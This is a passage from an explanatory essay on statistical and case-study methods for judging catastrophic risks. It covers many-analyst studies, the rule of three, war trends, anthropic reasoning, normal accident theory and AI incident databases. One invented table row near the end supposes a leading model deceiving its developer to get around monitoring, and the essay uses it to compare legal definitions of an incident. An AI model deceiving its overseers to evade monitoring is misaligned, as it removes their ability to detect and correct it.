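The paradox also disappears if the theory implies a size as well as a direction. A study of 10,000 people measures a correlation to within about 0.02, so a theory that implied a correlation of 0.3 would clearly fail if the study found 0.05. Few theories of catastrophe are that specific. The theory that complex plants have more accidents than simple ones, for example, implies only a direction, and a large enough survey of plants would probably find some difference whether or not complexity was the reason.

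### Seventy-three answers to one question

Statistics is supposed to be more rigorous partly because anyone with the same data can check the result. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) tested this by giving 73 teams, with 161 researchers, the same data and asking them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, a long-standing claim in political economy. The data included immigration figures and an international survey covering 31 countries, with up to five rounds between 1985 and 2016.

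The organisers tried to remove the usual temptation to favour a particular result. Every researcher who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, and each team submitted its plan before running the analysis. The teams still had many choices to make, such as which countries to include, how to measure immigration and how to handle people from the same country. Together they submitted 1,261 statistical models, no two identical, and 1,253 of these produced estimates.

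| Estimated effect of immigration on support for social policies | Share of estimates |
|---|---|
| Negative and significant, as the hypothesis implies | 25% |
| Not significant | 58% |
| Positive and significant | 17% |

The shares weight each team equally. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not be used to test it.

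To explain the spread, the organisers recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, and measured the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs. Together these accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. Breznau and colleagues concluded that results depend on many small choices that researchers hardly notice making.

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, interpret the same results very differently. Nine in ten estimates implied that a one-unit rise in immigration changes support by less than 4% of a standard deviation (the usual unit for how much people's answers vary), which is tiny by conventional standards. Because the teams had tens of thousands of survey answers, even tiny estimates could be statistically significant, and much of the variation that the organisers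 could not explain may have been ordinary sampling error. On this reading, most teams found almost no effect but described it differently.

The objection is a good one and closely fits Meehl's argument. In *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke agreed that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They added that the teams had relied on significance too. The share of a team's results that were significant was by far the best predictor of its conclusion, so a reader who saw only one team's paper could still have drawn the wrong main conclusion.

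It is less clear whether the researchers' politics affected their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined 71 of the teams, whose members had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. According to their earlier working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, teams that favoured immigration estimated more positive effects and teams that opposed it estimated more negative ones. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that this result depends on a coding error, which in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams that did not fit the pattern.

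The immigration question may be unusually hard, so a broader sample is useful. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 457 researchers reanalysed 100 published studies, with at least five working separately on each. About a third of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, and 74% reached the same conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite. Experimental results held up better than observational ones. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), 146 teams estimated the effect of one policy from the same data, and the middle half of their first estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points.

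So a single statistical analysis deserves less trust than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval reflects chance variation in the data but not the analyst's choices. Comparing a few cases may be no more reliable. If 73 historians worked through the same archive, they might disagree just as much, and it would be harder to find out why. Mathur and her colleagues could show that the teams disagreed less than it seemed because the teams' code is public.

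### Cases that influence one another

The calculations so far treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. King and colleagues note that a major early war or revolution may strongly affect later ones. Sewell raises the same objection to treating the Russian and Chinese revolutions as separate experiments. Having many cases does not solve this problem and can even hide it, by making it look as if there is more evidence than there is.

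Suppose that the 200 wedding guests sat at 20 tables of ten, that each table either ordered oysters for everyone or ordered none, and that a stomach virus spread easily between neighbours. Ten guests at one table then tell the caterer less than ten guests chosen from all over the room. A standard formula gives the number of independent guests that would be worth as much:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

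where n is the number of guests, m is the number at each table, and ρ measures how alike guests at the same table are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (all ill or all well together). If ρ is 0.3, the 200 guests are worth about 54. The confidence interval widens from 9 to 31 points to about −1 to 41, so the caterer can no longer rule out that the oysters were harmless.

The immigration study shows the same thing in real data. The survey had tens of thousands of respondents, but all those in Sweden in 1996 shared the same level of immigration, so 31 countries and five survey rounds give at most 155 measurements of the supposed cause. Only some teams adjusted for this.

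One disaster can make another more or less likely. One bankruptcy may cause the next, in which case the researcher has fewer independent events than the table lists. A bad accident may also frighten an industry into taking more care, so an early accident could be part of the reason the later record looks so safe.

### Counting events that have never happened

Testing for a change in risk takes far more data when the event is rare. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some condition doubles a risk, and wants an 80% chance of getting a significant result if it does. If the condition raises the risk from 10% to 20%, about 200 cases with the condition and 200 without it are enough. If it raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, she needs about 23,500 of each. This is one reason to test theories of accidents on small failures, which are common enough to count.

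When the event has never happened at all, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Statisticians use a simple rule to judge how high it could be. If the event has probability p on each of n occasions, and the occasions are independent, the probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

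Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%.

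There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since 1945. If we treat each year as an independent occasion, the upper bound on the annual risk is about 3/80, or 3.7% when calculated exactly. At that rate, a nuclear war would be about 98% likely within a century. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate can distort later calculations. Someone might list ten unrelated disasters that have not happened in 80 years and cautiously assign each a risk of 3.7% a year. The chance of at least one happening would then be 31% a year. But if all ten risks had been that high, the chance of none happening in 80 years would have been about one in ten trillion.

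Winkler and colleagues prefer Bayes' rule with starting odds that reflect what people already know. Starting odds meant to express ignorance don't avoid the problem, since there is more than one way to express it. If every yearly risk from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, 80 years without an event give an average estimate of 1.2%. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.6%. With so few data, the answer depends heavily on the starting odds.

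A more serious difficulty for technology is that the rule requires a constant probability (O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook). Suppose a technology grows more dangerous, so that the yearly risk doubles every ten years. Most of the past years were then much safer than the present one and provide little evidence about its risk. The same 80 years without an event would be compatible with a risk of about 19% this year, five times the usual bound.

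If the dangerous version of the technology is only five years old, the 75 years before it are irrelevant. Five years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above 45%. That record is too short to show that a new kind of AI system is safe, but it also gives no reason to think the risk is anywhere near 45%.

### Has war declined?

War has a long record, and researchers disagree about whether it shows a trend. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), argued that almost every kind of violence has fallen over the centuries. Part of his evidence was the "Long Peace" since 1945, in which the richest and most powerful countries have largely stopped fighting one another. He attributed this peace to causes such as trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing distaste for war.

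Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, objected that the size of wars makes such a trend very hard to establish. They examined conflicts over the past 2,000 years and found that deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme events are much more common than in something like human height. The largest of a thousand wars may account for much of the death toll, while the tallest of a thousand adults adds almost nothing to their total height.

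A power law is the usual way to describe a tail like this. Above some minimum size, the share of wars with more than x deaths falls in proportion to

x^(−α).

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted such a curve to battle deaths in wars between states since 1823, in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). His figures correspond to an α of about 0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 70% less common, since 10^(−0.53) is roughly 0.3.

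| Battle deaths above | Share of wars with more than 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 30% |
| 1 million | 9% |
| 10 million | 3% |

When α is below 1, the curve has no finite average. A war cannot kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb adjusted for this limit. They still found that the true average for large wars was considerably higher than the average in the record. A typical sample contains few or none of the very worst wars, so the record usually makes large wars look less deadly than they are. The lower average deaths after 1945 are therefore weak evidence of a decline, since a single war could reverse the comparison. Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the time between very large wars.

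To test how surprising the quiet since 1945 is, Clauset simulated histories in which wars kept breaking out at the same rate and with the same range of sizes as in the full record. Long quiet periods were fairly common in these simulations. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

The rule of three roughly explains why the wait is so long. There were two world wars in the 122 years from 1823 to 1945, or one every 61 years. At that rate, the chance of 80 years without another is about 27%, which is not unusual. The chance falls to 5% only after 183 years (three times 61), about a century from now. Clauset's calculation covers many more wars, but the wait is long for the same reason.

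Starting the count in 1945 also makes the peace look more impressive than it is. People chose that year because they knew what came before and after it, and a period that begins just after the largest war on record nearly always looks peaceful by comparison.

The 80 years without a world war since 1945 slightly support Pinker's view that the risk has declined. If the risk had halved in 1945, the chance of 80 such years would be 52%, compared with 27% if nothing had changed, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of a decline. Even if the risk had vanished, the ratio would be less than 4, so the record could not have supported Pinker much more strongly. The lack of a significant trend is therefore no evidence that the danger is unchanged. Pinker has also replied to Taleb that he never claimed a major war had become impossible.

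To get stronger evidence, researchers have to examine the causes Pinker proposes, for example by tracing why a particular crisis between great powers did not become a war. The statistics of past wars are also of little use for estimating how bad the next one might be. Nuclear weapons may well have made war between great powers less likely, but they have also made it possible to kill far more people within hours.

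### Histories that nobody survived to record

If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the past look safer than it was. They compared this effect to survivorship bias, which also distorts a list of states if those that lost their wars are missing.

Suppose a disaster strikes half of 1,000 planets like ours, and the inhabitants survive it one time in ten. People will then remain on 550 planets, the 500 that escaped the disaster and the 50 where the inhabitants survived it. People on only 50 of those 550 planets, or 9%, will find the disaster in their records, although it struck 50% of the original 1,000. Survivors who treat their own history as a fair sample will badly underestimate the risk.

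The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that we could never observe some histories, but denies that this biases what we infer from the record. We can illustrate the disagreement by adding a rival hypothesis that the disaster strikes only 5% of planets.

| Out of 1,000 planets | Disaster strikes 50% | Disaster strikes 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with survivors | 550 | 955 |
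| Planets with survivors and no disaster in their records | 500 | 950 |

We are alive and find no such disaster in our records. If we take our survival for granted, we compare only planets with survivors. The probability of finding no disaster in the records is then 500/550 (91%) on the dangerous hypothesis and 950/955 (over 99%) on the safe one, a ratio of only 1.09 in favour of safety. If we count our survival as evidence too, the probabilities are 500/1,000 and 950/1,000, and the ratio is 1.9. We get the same ratio from ordinary statistics if we ignore the problem of survivors.

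There is good reason to count survival as evidence of safety, because people are more likely to be around to study history if their planet is safe. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being shot, but it would be strange to conclude that there is nothing to explain. The marksmen are far more likely to have missed on purpose than by chance.

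The example doesn't fully settle the matter. If the universe contains a vast number of inhabited planets, some will have survivors under either hypothesis. It is then less obvious what we learn from being among them, and philosophers disagree about how to reason in that situation. Still, Thomas's position seems more natural than ignoring the fact that we are alive.

Whether survival counts as evidence hardly matters for most of the disasters in this section. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would have left billions of others to write about it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence. The question matters more for extinction. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, and if survival counts as evidence, the rule of three puts the average yearly risk of extinction over that time below about 1 in 67,000. That is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes but not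 about technology, because no technology could have killed everyone for nearly all of those years.

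## How have the two methods fared on industrial and nuclear accidents?

Industrial accidents happen often enough to count, and the inquiries after the worst ones leave detailed records, so researchers can study them by either method. For forty years they have used both to study whether good management can prevent catastrophic accidents in very complicated technology. In 1984 Perrow argued that in some systems it cannot, a view called normal accident theory. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations were already preventing such accidents.

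### Perrow's theory

The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on those pumps' lines closed after maintenance. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened as it should and then stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the system had signaled it to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

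Each of these failures was small. Perrow blamed the way they combined, and he traced the danger to two properties of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that the process has little slack, so steps follow one another quickly and nobody has time to pause the process or isolate the failed part. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that surprises its operators and spreads before they can work out what is wrong. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

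Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, sorted technologies and organisations by these two properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Dams, rail transport |
| Complex interactions | Universities, mining | Nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft |

A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can upset seemingly unrelated equipment. A dam has no such hidden connections. Its failure may be impossible to stop, but it is easy to understand, and Perrow would class it as a component failure. His theory therefore covers only some disasters, and a burst dam is not evidence for or against it.

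Perrow gave two reasons why better management cannot remove the danger. First, backups and alarms add parts to the system, which creates new ways for parts to interact. Second, complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation, and he thought that no organisation could be both. In a complex system, the people closest to a problem need freedom to work out what is happening, whereas a tightly coupled system needs central control so that everybody carries out a rehearsed response at once.

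### Organisations that rarely fail

The Berkeley researchers, who included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, thought they had seen organisations do both. They studied two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of an electricity grid, all of which had good safety records despite obvious hazards. An aircraft landing on a carrier hooks a wire that the crew must first adjust to the aircraft's weight. At least three people control the setting, overseen by a senior officer. The ship has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may stop a landing.

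*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features such organisations are supposed to share. They have several independent channels for communicating and deciding, and they let the people nearest a danger respond to it. They also recruit people who will maintain a strong safety culture, train constantly, rehearse imagined failures, and learn from accidents and near misses.

This evidence has the weakness that Geddes found in studies of fast-growing economies. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the researchers chose organisations for their good records, so the practices they observed there can't be assumed to have produced those records. Bourrier (2011) also notes, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, that the researchers decided in advance which organisations were highly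 reliable. Many organisations would have good records by luck alone. If 1,000 organisations each had a 2% chance of a serious accident every year, about 545 of them would have a clean record after 30 years. Energetic training programmes would probably be common both among these organisations and among those that had accidents.

Leveson and colleagues also deny that these organisations are tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the contact between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft, and when a sailor stops a landing, the aircraft flies on, which is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, stopping a landing can send the aircraft towards another taking off from a crossing runway. If Leveson and colleagues are right, neither case contradicts Perrow, because he never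 said that accidents were unavoidable in loosely coupled systems.

The carriers also had an advantage in peacetime, when safety conflicts with few other goals. In wartime, crews are under pressure to launch aircraft quickly. In 1967, a rocket accidentally fired on the deck of the carrier *Forrestal*, off Vietnam, and the resulting fire killed 134 men. Leveson and colleagues add that carriers and air traffic control have changed slowly over decades, so their staff had time to learn the technology thoroughly. Few companies that compete on new technology have that much time.

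### Sagan's hard case

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other on American nuclear weapons. He saw the arsenal as a hard case for Perrow's theory, because if high-reliability theory was right anywhere, it should have been right there. Commanders had overwhelming reasons to avoid an accident and ample money for backups. They could train, isolate and discipline their staff more strictly than any company could, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Tsai used the same logic in studying a poor Chinese village where everything except the theory gave reason to expect bad roads.

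Comparing outcomes could not show which theory was right, because the catastrophe had not happened. Sagan therefore worked out what each theory implied about the history of the arsenal and checked those implications against declassified documents and interviews.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Catch errors before they spread | Sometimes create new dangers |
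| Discipline | Keeps safety first | Can help a unit hide its mistakes |
| Learning | Errors lead to corrections | Blame and secrecy allow errors to recur |

One of his near misses was on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. The Air Force had turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to watch for missiles. Its operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real attack. They told the national air defence command that a missile was about to land near Tampa, Florida. Other radars that could have checked the report were not operating, and the crisis had kept the office that normally warned of passing satellites busy with other work. The command learned that the alarm was false when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

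The other happened in Greenland in January 1968. The United States had an early-warning radar at Thule, and commanders worried that if the base fell silent, they would be unable to tell a broken communications line from a Soviet attack. They therefore kept a B-52 bomber flying overhead to report what had happened. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. A fire broke out in the cabin, the crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice several miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan asked what would have happened if the bomber had hit the base instead. The crash could have cut the base's communications and destroyed the bomber that served as their backup at the same moment, which is what commanders expected to see in a surprise attack.

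Sagan concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory much better than its rival. Backups, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe, and officials had covered up some incidents that others could have learned from. He predicted that a serious accident would eventually happen unless the United States radically changed how it kept its weapons ready.

The Thule crash is strong evidence that a backup can produce the very signal it was there to rule out, and one case is enough to show that this is possible. There is also good evidence of poor learning. In November 1979, a training exercise on an air defence computer looked to officers like a real attack, as the test tape in New Jersey had 17 years earlier. An organisation that learned well from its errors would have been less likely to repeat this one.

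His verdict on the overall danger has weaker support. Leveson and colleagues remark that one reader could take his near misses as proof of how lucky we were, and another as proof of how well the defences worked. Suppose there were ten serious near misses, each with the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe. Since none did, we can rule out a chance above about 26%, but it could still have been 20%, which would mean we were very lucky, or one in a million.

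How each near miss ended also provides some evidence. The bomber missed the base by luck, since nobody prevented it from hitting. In 1962, commanders waited for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, so the false warning counts at least partly as a defence that worked. Sorting all the near misses this way could help show which reading is right, although even a burning bomber may have been unlikely to hit the one place that mattered.

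The case was a hard test for Perrow's theory only because the organisation favoured the rival theory. The technology favoured Perrow's, since nuclear weapons are in the part of his chart where he expects accidents. The dangerous incidents are strong evidence against any claim that backups, discipline and learning are sufficient for safety, but weaker evidence on whether an accident was inevitable. The absence of any accidental explosion is also weak evidence on that question, since even a yearly risk of 1% would have left a 62% chance of none between 1945 and 1993.

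### Wolf's refineries

Counting accidents across Perrow's chart seems an obvious way to test his theory, and Leveson and colleagues argue that the theory fails. Commercial aircraft have very few accidents although he classed them as complex and tightly coupled, while mining is dangerous although he classed it as loosely coupled. They also cite the poor record of refineries and chemical plants, arguing that he put manufacturing in the safest part of the chart. That example is unfair because he put chemical plants in the most dangerous part.

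Their better objection is that comparing industries mixes up how likely an accident is with how much harm it can do. An accident at a bakery would never poison a town, however complicated the production line. To learn whether complexity matters, researchers have to compare systems with similar hazards.

Frederick Wolf did this by staying within one industry. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reports that there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow published it. According to Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units joined by pipes, which he called links, and by nodes, the points where workers monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of units, links and nodes to calculate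 an index of complexity, the largest number of different states the refinery could be in.

Such an index grows quickly with the number of control points. If each point could be low, normal or high, ten points would allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and 20 would allow about 3.5 billion. No operator could have seen more than a tiny fraction of them, which is the situation Perrow described.

Wolf found that complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he then studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, focusing on each refinery's resources, which he treated as a factor in coupling. A company short of money may keep fewer spare parts and less storage, so a problem in one unit reaches the next sooner. He found a statistically significant relationship between resources and accidental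 releases (p = 0.01). As a simple correlation, it would be about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9% of the variation among refineries.

In 2007, Wolf and a colleague, Sampson, reported evidence for a more specific implication of the theory. Perrow did not claim merely that complexity and coupling each add some risk. He claimed that they are dangerous together, which researchers can test by adding a product to the regression equation:

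releases = a + b × complexity + c × coupling + d × (complexity × coupling) + error.

Suppose a simple, loosely coupled refinery has two releases a year, and either complexity or tight coupling alone raises the figure to three. If the effects just add up, a refinery with both properties should have four. Perrow's theory implies that it should have more, perhaps eight, and d measures the excess. Testing for this excess is better than testing whether complex refineries have more accidents, because fewer rival explanations imply an excess.

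Refinery size is the most obvious rival explanation for the simpler result. A refinery with 20 units has more pipes and valves than one with ten, so it will have about twice as many leaks even if its units never affect one another. The number of possible pairs of units rises faster, from 45 to 190, so if interactions between units cause the releases, the larger refinery should have more releases per unit, not only more in total. A researcher using an index built from units, links and nodes cannot separate the two explanations without also allowing for size.

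The outcome being measured is also a problem. Refineries have to report releases above a certain quantity, which gives researchers enough events to count. But a corroded pipe can cause a reportable leak without any surprising interaction, and Perrow would call that a component failure. The statistics may therefore describe a kind of accident that his theory was not about. Sammarco adds that the index was specific to refineries, so nobody could use it to compare a refinery with a reactor.

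Wolf took the result for resources as support for Perrow, but it also supports the high-reliability researchers. He suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If so, managers could make a plant safer by spending more on slack, which is close to what those researchers believed. But *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a related analysis of 70 refineries over the same years, found that capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not significantly related to either releases or injuries. The spending may have had no effect, or the refineries with the worst records may have been spending the most to improve them.

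Sammarco knew of only one earlier attempt to measure Perrow's concepts when he devised a laboratory test. He had 32 people operate a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting system. Each person used both versions in random order, so differences between people could not explain the result. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of his 15 measures of complexity were related to their answers. These results support one step in Perrow's argument, that complexity makes a system harder to understand. The experiment did not test whether operators' confusion leads to accidents, and the simulation could not cause serious injuries.

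### What the histories and the counts each found

Wolf could not have discovered the danger of the monitoring bomber by counting. An analyst with a table of nuclear bases would probably have recorded the bomber as an extra safeguard, which would have made Thule look safer than a base without one. Sagan had to follow the events to learn what the bomber was for, and then ask what commanders would have seen if it had crashed elsewhere.

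The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a similar case. Leveson and colleagues describe how its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded. The software treated this signal as contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early. The legs, software and engines all did what their specifications required, so a table of failed components would have been empty. Perrow's definition of an accident requires something to fail, and this case shows that the definition is too narrow. It also shows why backups are of limited use, since a second computer running the same software would have shut off the engines too early as well.

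Sagan's discovery of cover-ups is a problem for studies that rely on counts, because units that hide their worst errors report fewer incidents than they had. A statistician who compared air bases by their reported incidents could conclude that the most secretive one was the safest.

On the other hand, a history of a single refinery could not have shown that releases vary with resources across 70 refineries. Wolf's figures also give some idea of how large the effect is, whereas Sagan could not say whether the arsenal was ten or a thousand times as dangerous as its commanders believed.

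### Could anything refute the theory?

The Berkeley researchers answered Sagan and Perrow in a journal exchange in 1994. In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that Sagan had turned a description of how a few unusual organisations work into a theory that anyone who copied them would be safe. Perrow thought Sagan had improved normal accident theory by considering power and the interests of groups within an organisation, and Sagan argued for putting such interests at the centre of the subject. La Porte and Rochlin considered the two approaches complementary, because one is about why accidents happen and the other is about how some organisations avoid them for so long. They also complained that no period of safe operation, however long, would count against Perrow's theory.

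That complaint is correct about the word "inevitable". For any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of at least one accident approaches 100% over time. At a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of an accident within 50 years is 92%, and at 0.01% it is 0.5%. An accident is inevitable in this sense in both cases, but only the first risk should worry someone deciding whether to build the plant. Perrow would have had to give a rate, or at least a range, to make the claim testable.

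Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, agree that a clean record never excludes a future accident, and add that whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. One example is a 1980 accident in Arkansas, mentioned in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. A technician dropped a heavy socket into the silo of a Titan II missile, it pierced a fuel tank, and the missile exploded some hours later. If the system is only the missile, a falling tool broke a component. If it also includes the crew, their tools and the distant officers who had to approve the response, several small failures interacted. Both descriptions are true, but only the second makes the explosion a normal accident. Silvast and Kelman conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable but is still worth teaching, because engineers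 and managers do not act as though it were true.

High-reliability theory can escape refutation as easily. When an organisation with all the right practices has a disaster, the theory's defenders can decide that the organisation was never highly reliable. Safety practitioners in the American process industries reasoned similarly when accidents fell less than they had hoped after new regulations required formal safety management. They concluded that companies had not adopted "effective" management. That may be true, but if the only sign of effective management is a lack of accidents, the explanation can never be shown to be wrong.

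In 1999 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticised Perrow's theory for having poorly defined concepts and no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling, and for covering very few accidents. He later argued that it did not even fit Three Mile Island. A valve like the one that stuck open there had also stuck open at an Ohio reactor 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island were never properly warned. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) describes his study of the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. The company had a standard procedure for imagining everything that might go wrong in a plant, but had applied it to only some of the risks at Longford. Its parent, Exxon, was already using the procedure on the other risks elsewhere.

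Hopkins's cases show that ordinary care could have prevented particular accidents that looked unavoidable. Perrow could reply that a complex plant would have had a different accident later, but he could say this after every investigation, which would protect his theory from the best evidence against it. A fairer test would be to count how often people ignored warnings, both in complex plants that had serious accidents and in those that did not.

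In 2009, Samir Shrivastava and two colleagues argued that the two theories appear to conflict because they describe accidents at different points in time. High-reliability research concerns the long period in which staff notice small errors and correct them, and normal accident theory concerns the stage at which errors have begun to interact faster than anyone can follow. Shrivastava and his colleagues admitted that this reconciliation did not make either theory refutable, and then recast Perrow's theory so that it could be refuted.

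Perrow rejected the proposal. According to the proposers' rejoinder, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), he insisted that normal accidents are inevitable whatever practices an organisation follows, and that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been running. This is hard to reconcile with his 1984 view that better organisation and technical improvements had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. He could consistently say that only a redesign, not the passage of time, changes these properties. But then the managers who order the redesign have made the system safer, and his disagreement with the high-reliability researchers becomes much smaller.

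One version of Perrow's theory can still be refuted: among systems with similar hazards, the complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow conceded that he may have classified some systems by their accident records, calling a system simple because it had few accidents and then looking for evidence that it was. He therefore recommended testing the scheme on systems he had not used, with stricter measures. Leveson and colleagues propose scoring the design of each plant rather than a whole industry, since two nuclear reactors can differ greatly.

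Engineers who have not seen the accident records could do the scoring. They could also score the same plants again after a redesign that added storage between units or removed a shared pipe. If releases did not fall at the plants that had become simpler and more loosely coupled, relative to similar plants that had not changed, that would count against Perrow's theory. Each plant would be compared with its earlier self, so differences in size between refineries could not produce the result.

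## What can counts of AI incidents test?

Wolf could count accidents because American refineries have to report releases above a certain quantity, and he knew how many refineries he was studying. Researchers who count AI incidents usually have neither advantage. Most records exist because a journalist or user thought something was worth publishing, and they leave out the times people used the same systems without trouble.

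### How four collections find and sort incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and a leaderboard of contributors encourages more reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the database as covering any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, whether the harm is to people, property or the environment. By September 2026 its numbering had reached 1697. That entry is about a former police officer in California who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her partners, so it is evidence about human misuse but not about misaligned goals.

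The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from the public. It covers disruptions, losses, emergencies and crises that become public and cause or could cause harm.

MIT's incident tracker classifies incidents that the AI Incident Database has already collected, so adding the two totals counts the same incidents twice. The tracker's categories include the type of risk, the severity of the harm, and whether a human or an AI system caused it.

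The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software for nearly every step of tracking AI incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and about 1,000 of these events concern AI. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into *incidents*, in which an AI system led to actual harm, and *hazards*, in which it could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event belongs with one already on file.

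By November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times the highest number in the AI Incident Database in September. Both collections cover the same world, so the difference in size mostly reflects how they work. The monitor adds about ten incidents or hazards a day, according to its page, which elsewhere gives an average of 30.

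### What counts as an incident

The definitions differ most on near misses and possible future harm. The first three events in this table are invented. The last resembles a German official's warning that AI may eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, which the OECD's monitor lists as a hazard.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | "Serious incident" in EU law | "Critical safety incident" in Californian law |
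|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's AI system recommends too high a dose, and the patient dies | Yes | Incident | Yes | No |
| A nurse notices the dose and withholds it | Yes | Hazard | No | No |
| A leading model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test, and makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Arguable | Hazard | No | Yes |
| An official warns that AI will eliminate jobs | Probably not | Hazard | No | No |

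The European and Californian definitions each cover a different one of the four events. A count under the European definition would miss the deception, which is the event that matters most for the theory of misaligned goals.

Including near misses can also reverse a trend. Suppose that hospitals get better at catching bad advice from their AI systems.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 100 | 60 |
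| Near misses | 100 | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 240 |

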